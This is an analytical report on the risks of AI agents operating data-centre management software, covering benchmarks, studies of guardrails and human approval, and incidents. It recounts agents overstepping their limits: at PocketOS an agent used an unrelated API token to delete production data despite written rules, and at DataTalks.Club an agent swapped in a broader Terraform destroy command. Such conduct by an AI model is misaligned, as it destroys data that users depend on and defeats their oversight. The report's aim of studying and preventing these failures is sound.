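| OmniTool | 50.0% (15 runs) | 11.5 | 36.7% (11 runs) | 13.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 43.3% (13 runs) | 14.5 | 20.0% (6 runs) | 16.7 |

The step averages are easy to misread because they count each failed run as 20 steps. With failures excluded, InfraMind's runs on openDCIM with the 32B model averaged about 4.5 steps, Agent S2's about 8, and OmniTool's only 3. OmniTool's average is probably so low because it finished mostly easy tasks.

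InfraMind had practised on these products, and the other agents apparently hadn't. The comparison is therefore good evidence that practice helps, but weaker evidence that InfraMind would beat the others if they had practised too. Lin and colleagues also don't say whether the practice tasks InfraMind generated overlapped with the test tasks. With only ten test tasks per product, a few overlaps could change the scores a lot.

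### What the preparation contributed

Lin and colleagues repeated the test with parts of InfraMind removed, on openDCIM but not on EcoStruxure IT. With the 32B model, success fell from 83.3% to 50.0% without the stored plans, and to 36.7% with neither the plans nor the exploration. With the 7B model, it fell from 80.0% to 40.0% and then to 23.3%. With neither, the 32B model did worse than all three competitors, so InfraMind's lead came from the exploration and stored plans.

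The plans seem to have mattered most. They account for 10 of the 30 runs with the larger model and 12 with the smaller one, while exploration alone added four and five, which could easily be chance. But InfraMind also uses the results of exploration to invent its practice tasks, so the two parts aren't really separate. Lin and colleagues didn't test plans without exploration or remove the map of screens to see what it contributed.

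Changing the underlying model made surprisingly little difference. The full system succeeded in 80.0% of runs with GPT-4o and 76.7% with Google's Gemma-3-27B, and all four models finished within two runs of each other. The same problem may have limited all of them, perhaps the software that detects buttons or one or two tasks that none of them could do. If so, a newer model might improve InfraMind less than expected.

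### How much 25 successes out of 30 prove

Thirty runs are too few for a precise success rate. A standard way to estimate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 25/30 and n = 30, the interval runs from about 66% to 93%.

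Even this is too optimistic, because it assumes 30 independent runs. Lin and colleagues ran ten tasks three times each, and an agent that can't find a particular menu will probably fail the same task again. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size,

n_eff = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of repeats per task and ρ measures how closely the repeats agree, from 0 for no connection to 1 for identical results. If the three runs of each task always gave the same result, the 30 runs would be worth only ten, and the interval would widen to about 52% to 96%. The true value of ρ is somewhere in between, but Lin and colleagues describe little variation between runs on the easy and medium tasks, which suggests that it was fairly high.

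The results depend on the choice of tasks, which no formula can correct for. Lin and colleagues picked tasks they considered typical of data-centre work, but another operator's work may be harder or use parts of the software that they left out. On openDCIM, InfraMind beat the best competing agent by seven runs out of 30, which is borderline even if the runs were independent. Its lead of 12 runs on EcoStruxure IT is much more convincing.

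Even if the true success rate is 83.3%, an agent that performed 20 such tasks a day would fail at three or four of them. Whether an operator could accept that depends on what happens when the agent fails.

### A failed run may be harmless, or may not

InfraMind's benchmark gives the same failing score to an agent that gives up after 20 steps without changing anything and an agent that deletes the wrong server. Lin and colleagues don't break the failures down by what the agent did.

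If agent X completes 80 of 100 tasks and stops harmlessly in the other 20, while agent Y completes 90 and deletes the wrong record in the other 10, Y has the higher success rate, but most operators would prefer X. A more useful test would count wrong changes separately from harmless stops and requests for help. It isn't clear how the InfraMind test scored a run in which the agent stopped to ask a person for approval.

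A run that completes its task can also do damage. An agent might delete the right server but also change the position of another one. A judge who checks only for the deletion would mark the run as a success. Catching the second change requires comparing the whole database before and after the run, and Lin and colleagues don't say that their judges did so.

The example tasks involve reading information, moving between screens and changing records. None of them requires the agent to switch an outlet or change a cooling setpoint, so the results can't show how well InfraMind would handle control commands.

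Lin and colleagues say that real data-centre deployments support their approach, but they give no data from any and list real-world deployment among their future work. They also claim that InfraMind copes with changes to the interface, but none of the reported experiments includes such a change. An operator would have to recheck the stored routes after each software update, and probably repeat the exploration.

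### What a snapshot can't rehearse

Snapshots let the agent try a button without knowing in advance what it does. Lin and colleagues claim that this allows safe exploration of everything the software can do. That is true only if the software cannot change anything outside the virtual machine.

A snapshot in the original OSWorld, a widely used benchmark for computer-use agents, holds the open applications, the files and the window layout, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026). openDCIM is a web application that keeps its records in a database on a server. If the server and database run inside the agent's virtual machine, a rollback restores a deleted record. If the virtual machine holds only the browser, the restored screen shows the record, but it is still missing from the database.

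The agent would then also learn something false. Suppose it clicks "Delete" on the order-database server's entry, and the system restores the snapshot. When the agent next clicks "Refresh", the page reloads from the database and the server disappears from the rack drawing. Comparing the two screens, the model reasonably infers that "Refresh" deletes a server.

With live equipment, the same procedure could switch off a rack. A page might have a separate "off" button for each of the 24 outlets on a PDU. The agent clicks each button in turn, and the system restores the screen after every click. The restored screen shows all 24 outlets on, but each click has switched off another outlet on the real PDU. A blacklist would prevent this if somebody had put the buttons on it and the matching software recognised them all.

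Lin and colleagues do not say whether the virtual machine was connected to real equipment, simulated devices or nothing during exploration. They also don't say where the two products' databases ran. Their results therefore can't show that exploring a live installation is safe, or how the agent would behave when its clicks have physical effects.

An operator who wants to use this method should start with a copy of the software that has no connection to the real equipment or the real database. Training there is less realistic, because when the agent switches off an outlet, the readings either stay the same or change at once, and no alarm goes off. The agent might never learn that a live reading can lag by five minutes. Simulated PDUs and cooling units with realistic delays would help, provided that the rollback resets them too, but someone would then have to check that the simulation behaves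 like the real data centre.

### What newer agents can do on ordinary computers

InfraMind beat agents that ran on models now several generations old. As of late November 2026, there appears to be no published rerun with current models and no successor tested on DCIM software. In *RSIAgent* (2026), an agent also explores unfamiliar environments by itself, but the tests cover general desktop and professional work.

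Newer agents do very well on short desktop tasks. On OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the original OSWorld, Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of tasks and the highest-ranked agent completed 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Agents need about 30 steps on average for these tasks, so they are not much longer than the ones Lin and colleagues used. A current model might therefore manage much of the InfraMind test without any practice, but it might equally get stuck on the sidebar icons, which ordinary office software doesn't prepare it for.

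Longer tasks are much harder for agents. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong and its collaborators, contains 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim with receipts from several places. They take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Tasks have about 27 checks each on average. The benchmark reports full completion, which is the share of tasks in which the agent passed every check, and a partial score, which is the average credit per task.

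For operations that can do damage, full completion is a better measure than partial score. Suppose a decommissioning job has ten equally weighted checks. An agent that gets the approval, copies the data and fills in every form, but then erases the wrong server's disks, could still earn a partial score of 90%.

When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. Scores have risen quickly since then. The table adds later results from Steel.dev, which collects published scores, and from the leaderboard on the *OSWorld 2.0* page of Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark.

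| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Run by the benchmark's developers on all 108 tasks |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | 44.33% | 77.67% | Snorkel leaderboard, maximum effort |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | 31.43% | 68.31% | Snorkel leaderboard, maximum effort |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.25% | 69.56% | Snorkel leaderboard, maximum effort |
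| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Developer's own run, with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not listed | 72.6% | Developer's own run, on the offline tasks only |

The ranking deserves little weight. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 twice with the same settings and doesn't explain why the two full-completion scores are 13 percentage points apart. No whole number of successes out of 108 gives 44.33%, so the higher entry probably averages several runs or leaves out some tasks. Steel.dev warns that the June and August versions of the benchmark differ in their tasks and grading. GPT-6 Astra's score covers only the offline subset, which has 82 tasks according to *RSIAgent*. Still, every full-completion score in the table is below 50%.

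For a data centre, the reasons for failure matter more than the exact scores. In the June tests, the agents rarely had trouble with individual clicks. They lost track of requirements, guessed instead of asking, skipped checks and missed information that arrived while they were working. An agent preparing to switch off feed A could similarly miss a message saying that feed B is under repair. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing errors. They did worse on longer tasks, and none of the models that the researchers compared by task length fully completed a task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

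OSWorld 2.0 also checks some of its tasks for harmful side effects separately from completion, which the InfraMind test didn't do. In one case, an agent successfully uploaded a project to a code-sharing site but published a secret access key with it. A DCIM benchmark could do the same by comparing all records and outlet states before and after each run and listing every change the task didn't call for.

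## How agents come to take destructive actions

Suppose a company wants to retire a test server, "orders-test-01", which sits in rack 14 of hall 2 just above the order-database server, "orders-db-01". A manager tells a GUI agent to "clean up the old test server in rack 14". She wants it to make a last backup, shut the server down, erase its disks and delete its record, all through the company's management software. The job might take 15 clicks, and the agent can make a mistake at any point from reading the request to checking the result. Lin and colleagues didn't break down InfraMind's failures by cause, so the evidence on causes comes from ordinary desktop and cloud work.

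### From the instruction to the click

1. The agent interprets the request. The manager means one particular server, but the rack also holds a second test server, which a team still uses once a month. "Clean up" could also cover the server's old backups, which she wants to keep.
2. The agent opens the software. The company has a training copy that shows the same halls and racks as the live system. If the agent mistakes the live system for the copy, it may press "Erase" just to see what happens. It could also open rack 14 in hall 3.
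3. The agent finds the server in a list, where "orders-db-01" is directly above "orders-test-01" and each row ends in a small bin icon. If the recognition model assigns an icon to the wrong row, the agent deletes the order database's record.
4. The agent clicks. While the language model was choosing the action, a new alarm appeared in a banner at the top of the page and pushed every row down by one. The spot where the agent saw "orders-test-01" now belongs to "orders-db-01".
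5. The agent meets an obstacle. The software won't delete a server that still has power connections in its record. The agent could remove the connections one by one, but instead it deletes the whole rack, intending to enter the other servers again afterwards.
6. The agent checks the result. When it clicked "Back up", the message "Backup started" appeared. The agent takes this to mean that the backup has finished, erases the disks, and destroys the only copy of the data.

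A confirmation dialog that names the server would probably stop an agent that had clicked on the wrong row, but not one that had misunderstood the request, because the dialog would show the name it expected. Malicious or careless text in tickets, labels or alarms can also mislead an agent.

### A correct click on an old screen

Researchers usually test GUI agents as if the screen stays the same while the model thinks, but a DCIM screen keeps changing as readings and alarms arrive. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) measured how a changing screen affects agents, using only agents that had first passed a test with the screen held still.

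In the test closest to the server-retirement example, a banner moved a button two seconds after the page appeared. When the agent clicked where the button had been in its first screenshot, it missed in all 100 trials. When the controlling program updated the position from a newer screenshot just before the click, the click hit the button in all 100. The agent had chosen the right button every time, so a better model wouldn't have helped unless it was also much faster.

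The chance of such a change depends on how often the page moves and how long the agent takes. If banners appear at random at a rate of λ per second, and t seconds pass between the screenshot and the click, the chance that at least one appears in between is

1 − e^(−λt).

One of Chen and Wang's agents took 5.3 seconds to respond. With a delay of 5 seconds and 12 banners an hour, the chance that a banner appears during the delay and causes a misplaced click is about 1.7% for each click, and about 22% for at least one in a 15-click task. With 120 banners an hour, as might happen during a cooling failure, the chance rises to 15% for each click. The banner rates are invented, and many of the misplaced clicks would be harmless, but an agent is clearly most exposed to this error when the data centre is already in trouble.

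The obvious remedy is to take a new screenshot and ask the model again, but this takes time. In another of Chen and Wang's tests, the agent had to click a slowly drifting balloon. The original click hit it every time, but asking the model again took so long that every click missed. When the balloon jumped once and then stayed still, asking again worked in 99 of 100 trials. A DCIM page with an occasional banner is more like the jumping balloon, so asking again should usually work.

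Updating the click position doesn't help if the right action has changed. Chen and Wang's example is a trading signal that reverses while the agent is deciding what to do. In a data centre, feed B might fail while an agent is preparing to switch off feed A. The "off" button would still be in the same place, but pressing it would now cut power to the rack.

Chen and Wang tested a controller of their own design on five small, artificial tasks. They counted misses without recording what the stray clicks hit, so their results show how easily an agent can miss its target but not how often it would delete the wrong server. An operator who tests an agent on a quiet copy of the software may never see the problem.

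### Harmless requests with harmful results

An agent can also press the button it meant to press and still do damage, because it misunderstood what the user wanted. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system called AutoElicit to find ordinary-looking requests that cause such harmful misunderstandings.

1. A language model takes a harmless desktop task from the OSWorld benchmark, thinks of some damage an agent could plausibly do during it, and slightly rewords the instruction to make that damage more likely.
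2. Other models check that the new wording is realistic, has a safe interpretation and doesn't ask for the damage.
3. A GUI agent carries out the instruction, and a model examines what it did.
4. If the agent did no harm, the system rewords the instruction and tries again, up to ten times.

In one case, the user wanted to set up an account with limited access, and the agent turned on password logins for the entire computer. Jones and colleagues started from 361 combinations of a task, a possible harm and a reworded instruction. On operating-system tasks, they found a harmful version for 72.5% of the combinations they tried with Claude Haiku 4.5, 81.6% with OpenAI's Operator and 85.0% with Claude Opus 4.5. On tasks across several applications, the figures were 60.8%, 67.8% and 86.7% respectively. The evaluating model rated the harm as high or critical in about one in ten of Haiku's cases.

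These percentages are not the rates an operator should expect in daily use, because the system kept rewording a request until something went wrong. For Haiku and Operator, Jones and colleagues included only tasks that had caused no harm in five runs with the original wording. Human reviewers confirmed 79.5% of a sample of the reported harms. Operators can learn more from the finding that small changes in wording can strongly affect whether an agent does harm, and that the same wordings often lead other agents to do harm too. When Jones and colleagues gave 117 confirmed instructions to seven other agents, each agent did harm at least once in three attempts on 35.0% to 53.8% of the instructions.

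Vague requests to clean up repeatedly led agents to delete too much. The manager's instruction about the test server is this sort of request. "Delete the record with serial number X, and stop if anything else would change" leaves much less to interpretation, although she would have to know in advance what else might change. Jones and colleagues deliberately excluded misclicks, so any errors in reading or clicking the screen would add to their rates.

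*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also used harmless instructions, but all 300 of its tasks were written by hand. In 159 tasks, the danger was already on the screen, for instance in a fake login page or a misleading pop-up. In the other 141, the agent did the harm through its own actions, such as forwarding a document that contained passwords. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did harm in 73.0% of all tasks, and most of the other agents exceeded 90%. Claude Opus 4.5 did harm less often, in 54.7% of the tasks with dangers on the screen and 40.4% of the rest.

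Ding and colleagues ran each task three times and counted it as harmful if any of the three runs did harm. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate in a single run could therefore be between about 24%, if each harmful task went wrong only once, and 73%, if it went wrong every time. Only 14 of the tasks involved sabotaging a system, so one task changes that category's rate by seven percentage points. Many of the rest involved fraud, harassment or misinformation, which have little to do with running a data centre.

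An analysis of when agents refuse found that refusals mostly came in the first few steps and rarely later. Retiring a server starts with harmless steps, such as opening a rack and reading a record, and ends with the dangerous ones. An agent that considers the risks only at the start could therefore continue to "Erase" without reassessing them.

Dividing the work among several agents made the results worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 73.0% to 92.7% when one model planned the task and another operated the screen. Ding and colleagues think the separate instructions hide the purpose of the whole task. A model told only to "click Erase, then click OK" can't tell whether anybody has made a backup.

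### A preference learned from a trivial chore

Some agents keep notes from one session to the next so that users don't have to repeat their preferences. Suppose an agent asks permission before deleting a dummy record in the DCIM software, and the user replies that there is no need to keep asking. A month later, the agent has to retire the test server. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents carry a preference like this over to more serious work.

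Liang and colleagues gave agents 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file or revoking an unused access token. When the agent first asked for confirmation, the simulated user objected in one of six ways. The agent then finished the chore and wrote itself a note. They loaded this note into a new session with a high-stakes simulated task, in which looking around would reveal a reason to ask the user before going ahead. In other tasks, the agent could discover the problem by running a check.

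Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in less than 1% of runs. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66–81% of runs and Opus in 35–58%, depending on the set of tasks. The notes discouraged the agents' own checks as well as questions to the user, although the user had objected only to the questions. The notes had the same effect in everyday tasks unrelated to coding.

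A model compared 599 notes written by the agents with the original instructions and rated 93.0% of them as recording broader permission than the user had given. Accurate notes wouldn't solve the problem completely, because the two models tested still acted unsafely in 10–60% of runs when Liang and colleagues gave them the original conversation instead of a note. Reading the notes isn't a reliable safeguard either, because a note's breadth didn't consistently predict the agent's behaviour.

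The batch results are worrying for data centres. In these tasks, the agent had to carry out a list of previously reviewed decisions, one of which was harmful. Sonnet acted unsafely in about 83% of runs, whether it had the notes or the original conversation. A similar failure in a data centre would be deleting all 30 servers on an approved retirement list when one of them is back in use. Liang and colleagues designed the tasks to bring out this failure and mostly tested models from one company, Anthropic, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. The comparison with and without notes is still strong evidence because the task stayed the same.

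### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depend on, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running Claude Opus 4.6, and it worked through a programming interface, not a screen. The company's founder described the event a day later (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), and Railway, which hosted the database, published its own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

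The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which is used for testing changes, when it found that a stored login didn't match the one the system expected. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found an API token, which works like a password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to send Railway a delete request. The volume held production data, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

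According to both accounts, there was no request for confirmation. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to cancel, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. A Railway employee explained this difference to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, in a support thread titled *Postgress volume lost*. Railway has since given API deletions the same 48-hour delay.

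Crane says that he created the token only to manage web addresses, had no warning that it could delete volumes, and couldn't have limited its permissions. Abdelwahab says that Railway did offer narrower tokens, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, the agent had far more power than its task required. According to Crane, Cursor and the project also had written rules against destructive commands, but these did not stop the agent.

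Reports conflict over whether the data was permanently lost. Railway stored the ordinary backups with the volume, so they disappeared too, and PocketOS at first had to return to a three-month-old copy. Crane spent the next day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. His post dates from this period, and articles based on it describe a permanent loss. Railway also kept separate disaster backups, and Abdelwahab later wrote that PocketOS was running again with all its data. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery, and *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) attributes the news to both Crane and Railway. No outsider seems to have checked that the recovery was complete.

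Railway couldn't promise a similar recovery for every deletion. A later customer who had deleted data from inside a database asked for help in the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The customer was told that PocketOS's case was very different because PocketOS had lost an entire volume, for which Railway had a snapshot.

### Why a "confession" isn't evidence

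Crane later asked the agent to explain the deletion. The agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This may be true, but the model wrote the explanation after the event. It can produce a plausible account from the conversation and the known outcome without any record of what caused its earlier action. An apology is also easy to believe because it sounds candid.

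An earlier case shows that such statements can be wrong about simple facts. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a database during a freeze on changes, and later wrote that it had panicked. The agent also told the user that the data could not be restored. According to Vanlightly, the user tried anyway and recovered it.

The text a model writes before it acts is somewhat better evidence. Jones and colleagues use it to separate deliberate actions from slips, though they warn that it may not reflect the model's real reasoning either. Logs and screenshots are more reliable records of what the agent saw and did. To find the cause, an investigator could repeat the task in an isolated copy of the system, change one condition at a time, and see whether the agent still makes the mistake. At PocketOS, that might mean giving the volume a name that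 clearly marks it as production. Neither Crane nor Railway reports such a test, so why the agent chose that volume remains unknown.

### DataTalks.Club and a Swedish television series

On 26 February 2026, an agent deleted the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. Alexey Grigorev describes the incident in his newsletter (alexeyondata, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*). He was using the agent, Claude Code, with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a "state file". He had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to create duplicates.

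Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over the old state file, and the agent replaced the current one with it. The agent then switched from deleting items individually to Terraform's "destroy" command, which it described as "cleaner and simpler". That would have been reasonable with the state file it had replaced, but the old file covered the live course platform. The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and its snapshots. AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

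Fortune (2026) correctly traces the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop but leaves out the agent's choice of a much broader command. Grigorev blames himself for relying on the agent too much. He saw the agent announce the command, but he let it continue because its explanation sounded logical.

A Swedish case from October 2026 is much less certain, because the loss is confirmed but an AI agent's role in it is not. The broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* from November to 2027 because the edited episodes had disappeared. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* reports that the newspaper Aftonbladet's sources blamed an AI agent that the production company had allowed onto its server. TV4 later said the cause was a "human factor" and not AI, as Utley's *An Entire Season Of The Challenge Reportedly Got Deleted By AI*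 also reports. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* adds that the backup had failed but the raw footage survived.

### What carries over to GUI agents

The PocketOS and DataTalks.Club incidents both involved coding agents that used command or programming interfaces, so neither is evidence about graphical-interface errors such as misreading an icon or clicking on a row that has moved. A GUI agent might have done less harm at PocketOS, because deleting the volume through Railway's dashboard would have left 48 hours to undo it.

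An agent using a graphical interface could just as easily make the decisions that led to the losses. In DCIM software, it could delete a record to clear an error message, confuse the test system with the live one, or remove a whole rack because that takes fewer clicks than removing one server. Excessive permissions are just as dangerous, since an agent logged in with an administrator's account can press every button the administrator can.

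The difference between the two types of agent also depends on what else is on the computer. A GUI agent that controls the whole desktop may be able to open a terminal, find a stored token and send the same kind of request as the agent at PocketOS. Confining it to the DCIM window would prevent this, but only if something other than the agent's instructions enforces the limit.

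## Safeguards between the agent and the equipment

Some safeguards are part of the agent's own software and check each click before the agent makes it. Others are in the management software, the network or the equipment. Checks inside the agent are easy to add, but they usually rely on the same screen as the agent, so a screen that misleads the agent can also mislead them.

### InfraMind's three checks

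Lin and colleagues gave InfraMind three checks.

1. A blacklist holds pictures of dangerous buttons and screen areas. While the agent explores the software, an image-matching model compares every element on the screen with these pictures, and the agent skips anything that looks similar.
2. A confirmation dialog protects hazardous elements during real tasks. The system compares the element the agent is about to click with a database of sensitive controls. If it finds a match, a person has to approve or reject the click, or can take over the controls.
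3. A language model makes a risk judgment. It reads the user's instruction or the planned actions and decides whether they are harmful or outside safe limits. If so, the system warns the user and asks for confirmation.

In the server-deletion demonstration on openDCIM, InfraMind flagged a control as dangerous and showed a dialog for a person to confirm the action, while UI-TARS-1.5 went ahead without confirmation. This is a single case, and Lin and colleagues don't report how often the checks miss a dangerous action or interrupt a harmless one. The dialog would presumably also have appeared if InfraMind had chosen the wrong server, so the protection depends on whether the person notices the mistake.

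Image matching can't distinguish a harmless operation from a destructive one when the same "OK" button confirms both. Requiring a closer match doesn't help, because the pictures are identical. Suppose an agent clicks "OK" 200 times a day, and two of those clicks confirm a deletion. If the button is in the database, somebody has to answer 200 dialogs, 198 of them needless. If it isn't, both deletions go ahead unchecked.

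Matching the whole dialog box would distinguish "Save this note?" from "Delete this server?", but the boxes for "orders-db-01" and "orders-db-10" look almost the same. An agent may also confirm the operation by pressing Enter instead of clicking. The language model can catch some of these cases when it judges risk, because it reads the words, but an instruction to retire an old test server sounds harmless even if the agent has selected the order database.

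### How well a second model judges

InfraMind's third check is a guardrail model, an AI model that judges an agent's proposed action before the agent carries it out. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested such models on 324 proposed actions from ordinary desktop work. People had labelled each action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. Each model received the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, and had to choose the label. The best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was right 79.9% of the time.

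A second test measured whether this judgment prevents damage. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan built 45 tasks from ones the agent could already complete, keeping the instructions the same but altering the computer so that an easy shortcut would do harm. In one task, the user wants to clear their YouTube history, but the browser also holds history from other sites. Deleting everything completes the task but destroys records the user wanted to keep. A data-centre agent could make the same mistake by pressing "clear all" to remove one server's old alarms.

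Without a guardrail, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely, an unsafe rate of 37.8%. With the best guardrail model, it again completed 28 safely, and unsafe completions fell to 15, or 33.3%. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had succeeded without it. The difference of two unsafe runs could easily be due to chance.

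The 79.9% accuracy was misleading because many of the cases were easy. The best model labelled every action from ordinary runs correctly. On a measure from 0 to 1 that gives the three labels equal weight, the best model scored 0.80 overall, but no model scored above 0.48 on actions from the altered tasks. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan suggest that hazards that mislead the agent are also hard for the guardrail to recognise.

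A guardrail that scores well on one benchmark may do worse on other work. DeAction, a guardrail system running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, had reached 84% accuracy on its developers' own benchmark, but it reached only 58% on OSGuard's actions and labelled just 21% of the unsafe ones as unsafe. Operators would therefore have to test a guardrail on their own management software, using mistakes that look like normal work.

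### People who approve by habit

People who are asked to approve an agent's actions quickly get used to clicking "approve". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command.

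Only 13.6% of the testers refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It did much better than the guardrails did on OSGuard's altered tasks, probably because these commands were obviously dangerous.

Anthropic used these results to promote the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had less to lose in their artificial environment than an engineer responsible for a live hall. But even if data-centre staff were several times more careful, they would miss a lot. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

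People without professional software backgrounds did somewhat better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which simulated a day of email, purchases and file management. Among the 113 participants, those who had to approve every action let through about 40% of the actions that went beyond their requests.

Another group could set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as deleting something or spending money. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than the group that was asked to approve each action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the actions. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, 133 had a person's approval. If a data-centre operator never wants an agent to erase a disk, the rule should therefore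 be "never" rather than "ask".

More requests can even make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who gets tired. The chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of reviews before fatigue begins, s is the loss of reliability with each further review, and r_min is the lowest reliability. Turan sets s to 0.02 and r_min to 0.2. If C is 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

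Turan applied this model to 125 actions by a coding agent. In the simulation, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer had to check every action, and 42% got through when a guardrail sent the reviewer only the riskiest 64%. These results follow from the assumed fatigue curve, which also has a fresh reviewer performing better than Anthropic's testers, who missed most dangerous commands from the start.

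Some users turn approval requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Staff may therefore have approved the last 100 requests because they were tired, which would be a poor reason for an operator to relax the rules.

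### What an approval dialog should show

Better information helps people refuse unsafe requests. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from an agent doing office work. Half were unsafe. In one of these, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent's request to send the auditor a file looked fine, but the agent had earlier filled the file with the raw invoices.

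The volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe actions when they saw a short conventional request. Showing the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log reduced it to 32.5%. A fourth version contained the same facts as the log but stated the combined consequence in a sentence or two, with links to the evidence. The volunteers approved 24.2% with this version, but its advantage over the log is uncertain because the estimated range for the difference includes zero.

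The extra information raised the median decision time from 16 seconds with the short request to 33 seconds with the consequence version, and lowered approval of legitimate actions from 91.7% to 85.8%. Half a minute is a short delay before switching off a rack, but if the agent asks 200 times a day, decisions at that pace would take nearly two hours.

In a data centre, the dialog should identify the equipment and show its live load, what depends on it and how staff could recover. The table gives an example for an agent's request to switch off PDU A in rack 14 so that a technician can replace it.

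| Information | Example | Mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | "Replace PDU A in rack 14, hall 2", word for word | The agent is doing a different job |
| Asset identity and exact command | Switch off PDU A, with its serial number, hall and rack | The agent has opened rack 14 in hall 3 |
| Live load and age of the readings | 6 kW on A and 6 kW on B, read ten seconds ago; B can safely carry 8 kW | B can't carry the whole rack |
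| Dependants | Ten servers on both feeds and a network switch on A only | The switch will lose power |
| Means of recovery | A technician on site can reset a breaker; staff last tested the restart in March | Nobody is available to restore the power |
| Missing information | No reading from the cooling unit since 09:40 | The agent has treated a missing alarm as good news |

In this example, the combined load breaks the dual-feed rule, so a fixed rule should block the command before anyone sees a dialog. People then check what a fixed rule can't cover, such as whether the team that uses the network switch knows about the work.

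The dialog should take its facts from the management software and the equipment, because the agent's summary would repeat its mistake. Hossain and colleagues also tie the approval to the exact action, so the system has to check again if the agent changes the details afterwards. For a PDU, an approval should also expire after a few minutes, since the load on B may rise while the request is pending.

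An operator sometimes needs to do more than approve or reject an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two levels of control in Amazon's tools for building agents. One asks the user to confirm an action, and the other returns control to the operator, who can change the details or add information. With the second, an engineer who knows that the network switch has to stay on could move its cord to B before PDU A is switched off.

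### Typed commands and narrow permissions

Checks outside the agent work better when they receive a typed command instead of a click. A typed command names the operation and the object and gives each value in a fixed format, such as "set outlet 7 on the PDU with serial number X to off". A click is sent only as an instruction like "press the left mouse button at position 812, 440", so another program would have to work out what the click would do.

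A small program called a gateway can stand between the agent and the equipment and check each command. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025), a book chapter on reliable agents, recommends checking in stages. The gateway first checks that the command has a valid form, then that the agent has permission and the necessary conditions hold. Where possible, it tries the command in a simulation before sending it to the equipment. If any check fails, the command doesn't reach the equipment and a person receives an explanation. Nowaczyk says the design would need only minor changes for data-centre operations, but the chapter doesn't test it there.

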